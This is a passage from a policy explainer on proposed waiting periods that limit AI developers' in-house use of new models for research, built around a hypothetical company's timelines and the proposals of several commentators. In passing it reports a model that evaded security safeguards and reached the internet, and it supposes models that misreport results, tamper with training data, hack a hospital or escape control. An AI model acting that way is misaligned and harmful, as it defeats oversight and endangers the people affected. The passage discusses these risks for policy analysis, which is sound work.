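| About 1 June, then every three months | Send summaries of in-house risk to California and New York |
| After a critical incident | Tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days |

None of this changes Marlow's dates unless its own framework requires it to finish some tests first. If it cancels the sale, it has no obligations to meet on 1 May, and the public learns much less about the model.

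### The proposals of November and December 2026

Amodei published an outline of federal legislation on 30 November. Parekh points out that it would cover only companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess a model's risks each time they start training it or using it in-house, not only before selling it. They would also have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block in-house training and use as well as releases.

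The waiting period bears most directly on Marlow. For a set time, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Amodei is trying to draw a line between using AI to write data filters and speed up chip operations, as developers have done for years, and full recursive self-improvement with no human involvement, which would be dangerous.

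Anthropic's own 14-day version, which the company calls an experiment, exempts safety and security work. Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model from November to at least January, delayed the full in-house deployment of one model, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Parekh adds that the pause on releases will last until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, and that over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety and security.

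Patel likes the waiting period but would have it begin only when the public gets the model, because he considers AI research the more dangerous use. He wants the rule to cover the whole industry, and expects it to alert governments and prevent a dangerous concentration of power inside the leading company.

A week earlier, Brinton proposed a simpler rule that would let developers use only publicly released models for in-house research. Marlow's researchers could then start using the model on the day it went on sale. Brinton concedes that this wouldn't slow development enough by itself, but thinks it would make progress visible without badly hurting the companies' revenue or giving up the US lead over China.

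OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different kind of proposal on the same day as Amodei. They called for shared safety standards and for limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Unlike a waiting period before a company may use a finished model, a limit on intelligence would restrict what the company may build. Enforcing it would require measuring how far a model surpasses people, which is hard even for today's models because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

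### What each rule would delay

Marlow's plan to finish the successor on 1 August assumes that its researchers use the new model from 1 March. If they have to wait, they can carry on with the previous model, so the successor slips by less than the length of the wait. Let w be the wait in days, and let v be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the previous one. In w days with the previous model, the researchers do work that would have taken w/v days with the new one, so:

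delay to the successor = w × (1 − 1/v)

The table uses two invented values of v.

| Rule | Marlow may use the model to build its successor from | Delay if v is 1.5 | Delay if v is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current laws | 1 March | None | None |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 15 March | 5 days | 9 days |
| Amodei's proposal, 60 days | 30 April | 20 days | 40 days |
| Brinton's proposal | 1 May | 20 days | 41 days |
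| Amodei's proposal, 90 days | 30 May | 30 days | 60 days |
| Patel's proposal | 30 July | 50 days | 101 days |

All of these rules let Marlow start selling on 1 May, though Amodei's would also give the government power to block the sale. OpenAI's limit would cause a delay only if the successor were going to exceed it. Marlow would then have to stop or scale back the training until somebody raised the limit.

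A waiting period has the most effect when the new model is much better at research than the previous one. If the new model made programming ten times faster and the previous one already made it five times faster, v would be about 1.06, and even Patel's rule would delay the successor by nine days. This suits a rule meant to slow recursive self-improvement, because a company loses much more time over a model that could start a runaway loop than over a minor upgrade.

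Either Patel's or Brinton's rule would also remove the case for delaying the sale by two months. Marlow would want to sell as soon as possible, because its researchers couldn't use the model for their main work until it was on sale. With v at 1.5, getting the model ready 30 days earlier would bring the successor forward by 10 days.

That is also a danger, because a company would be tempted to build worse filters against misuse if doing so let it start its research a month sooner. Patel says companies should take the time to build proper safeguards, but his rule would work much better alongside mandatory testing like Amodei's. The release-first rules could also be very strict. Under them, Anthropic couldn't use its unreleased models for any capabilities research while its present pause on releases lasts.

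### Ordinary bugs and small upgrades

Suppose that on 5 March one of Marlow's experiments crashes because a line of code points to the wrong file. The new model could fix the line in a minute, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's rule against "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" would bar this. Correcting a file name is hardly research, but the experiment is, and it can't run until someone fixes the line.

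If the rules exempted ordinary tasks, a company could still do most of the work that improves models through a series of such tasks. Amodei gives writing a data filter as an example of unremarkable work, yet Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data has contributed more to recent progress than better methods.

A simpler rule would keep the new model away from the research code altogether during the waiting period. The previous model can fix the file name, so Marlow loses only a few minutes. Marlow can enforce the rule with access controls, and an inspector can check the logs to see which model made each change.

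The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also makes it a better programmer. Safety researchers often use the same training code as everyone else, so Marlow can't just block the new model from using that code. An embedded evaluator could read a sample of the jobs that staff labelled as safety work and check which ones improved the next model's scores.

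The proposed law would also apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Marlow could make three upgrades of four points each and gain 12 points without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that had completed its wait. The rule would also have to cover unfinished models, because a waiting period that starts after training would not stop researchers from using a nearly finished version.

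### A release in name only

Under Patel's rule, Marlow could list its model at $1 million per task on 1 May, make no sales, and start using it for research 90 days later. Anyone could buy it in theory, but the public would not have tested it.

A price limit would help if it were loose enough for real businesses. Anthropic earned about $6.80 per dollar spent on serving customers, so a limit of three times the running cost would ban ordinary pricing. A limit of twenty times would allow it and still rule out the million-dollar task, but the regulator would need access to the company's accounts. Marlow could still get around the limit by charging a normal price and allowing each customer only one request a day. Requiring a minimum amount of use by paying customers would prevent both the extreme price and the tight usage limit, though it would be unfair to a small developer whose model sold badly.

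### A public version that refuses AI research

Patel would let the public version refuse advanced AI research, so that it doesn't help foreign rivals during the 90 days. Under Patel's proposal, Anthropic, for example, could use Mythos for in-house research only if Fable had also been on sale.

The drawback is that customers never test the model on the work that worries people most. They might discover that it misreports the results of accounting jobs, but not that it tampers with training data. AdamYedidia has doubts about how much a period on sale without incident proves, but considers Patel's amendment a big improvement on Amodei's proposal. AdamYedidia would still prefer to stop frontier progress altogether.

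Brinton's rule has more problems here. If "publicly released" means exactly the version customers get, Marlow's researchers are limited to a model that refuses AI research, which is useless to them. Marlow would then have to choose between giving rivals a research tool and having none itself. If a version without the refusals counts as the same model, the regulator has to decide how much the two versions may differ. An outside evaluator could test both on a few hundred tasks that neither refuses. If the in-house version did much better, it would count as a different model and need its own release.

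### A foreign rival under no rule

Marlow's rival will finish an equally good model on about 1 July. If no rule applies to the rival, its researchers can use that model the same day. Under a 90-day wait, Marlow's researchers would start on 30 May, a month before the rival's. Under Patel's rule, they would start on 30 July, four weeks after the rival's, and Marlow would lose its four-month lead in the use that matters most for the next model.

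If the same rule applies to both companies, Marlow keeps its lead. A rival that also needed two months to prepare its model for sale would release it on 1 September and could begin using it for AI research on 30 November, four months after Marlow. Patel asks for an industry-wide rule for this reason. A company that adopted his rule alone would take a much bigger risk than Anthropic takes with its 14 days.

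US law can't cover a developer in China, however. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China and rarely more than a few months apart from each other. A delay of one or two months is shorter than the lead over China, but it would recur with every new model. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter export controls on chips and also wants to coordinate with China on safety. Brinton expects the US to stay ahead under a release-first rule, which is plausible if distillation doesn't help Chinese developers too much. But selling the best models to the public sooner would also let others distill them sooner.

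### Catching a company that cheats

From outside a company, a regulator can see whether a model is on sale but not which model wrote a change to the company's training code. It would need people inside with access to the logs. Amodei's embedded evaluators could fill that role. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that they would also need the right to report violations without the company's consent.

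The penalties would also have to be larger than those for paperwork violations. Under the previous estimates, getting a day further ahead of the rival costs Marlow about $2.2 million in lost sales. If Marlow is willing to pay that, breaking a 60-day rule to save 20 days is worth about $44 million to it, and a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it. The power to block the successor's sale or further training would be a much stronger threat.

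If Anthropic abandoned its voluntary rule, customers and staff might object, but no regulator could fine the company unless the rule was part of its safety framework. Anthropic describes its steps as experiments, which makes them easy to end.

### Whether a short wait is enough

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, supports waiting periods. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he uses modelling to estimate how long they would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

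| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous, so the real delay would probably be shorter. Still, the estimates suggest that 14 days would have more effect than Anthropic's more eye-catching decision to postpone pretraining. In Lifland's model, a six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

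Lifland's larger objection is that months aren't enough. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible and the US to negotiate an international slowdown. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. A cap is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips but have no reliable test of whether a model is safe enough. Still, Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust the companies' own judgement.

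Häggström argues that Anthropic should act alone. He supposes that it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a model that nobody can stop. A 14-day wait for each generation would delay that model by 84 days, which he considers optimistic because it assumes no progress during the waits. Lifland estimates that the same rule would cause a delay of two to four weeks, which supports Häggström's view that 84 days is optimistic. Häggström argues on moral grounds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

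Amodei replies to calls for a halt that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would halt if it stopped believing that safe development was possible. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the danger is. Somebody who thinks the next few models will probably escape control has little reason to care who builds them first. But competition doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than 30. With v at 1.5, 30 days would delay a successor by 10 days instead of 5, a small sacrifice even in a race where the leaders are a few months apart.

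The case for a voluntary rule depends partly on whether other companies copy it. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company adopts a safer practice and competitors follow because staff, customers and journalists start to expect it. He asks recruits who joined because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. If enough engineers chose Anthropic because of its waiting period, OpenAI might adopt one too.

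Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also argues that Anthropic can't lead without racing to build superintelligence, which makes its competitors hurry too. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. Mowshowitz takes that last admission as a reason to give up some of the lead. The two agree that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company should remain liable for harm it causes even if it has followed every safety rule. That liability would also cover in-house use. If Marlow waited the full 90 days and its model then broke into a hospital's computers while working on the successor, the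 hospital could still sue.
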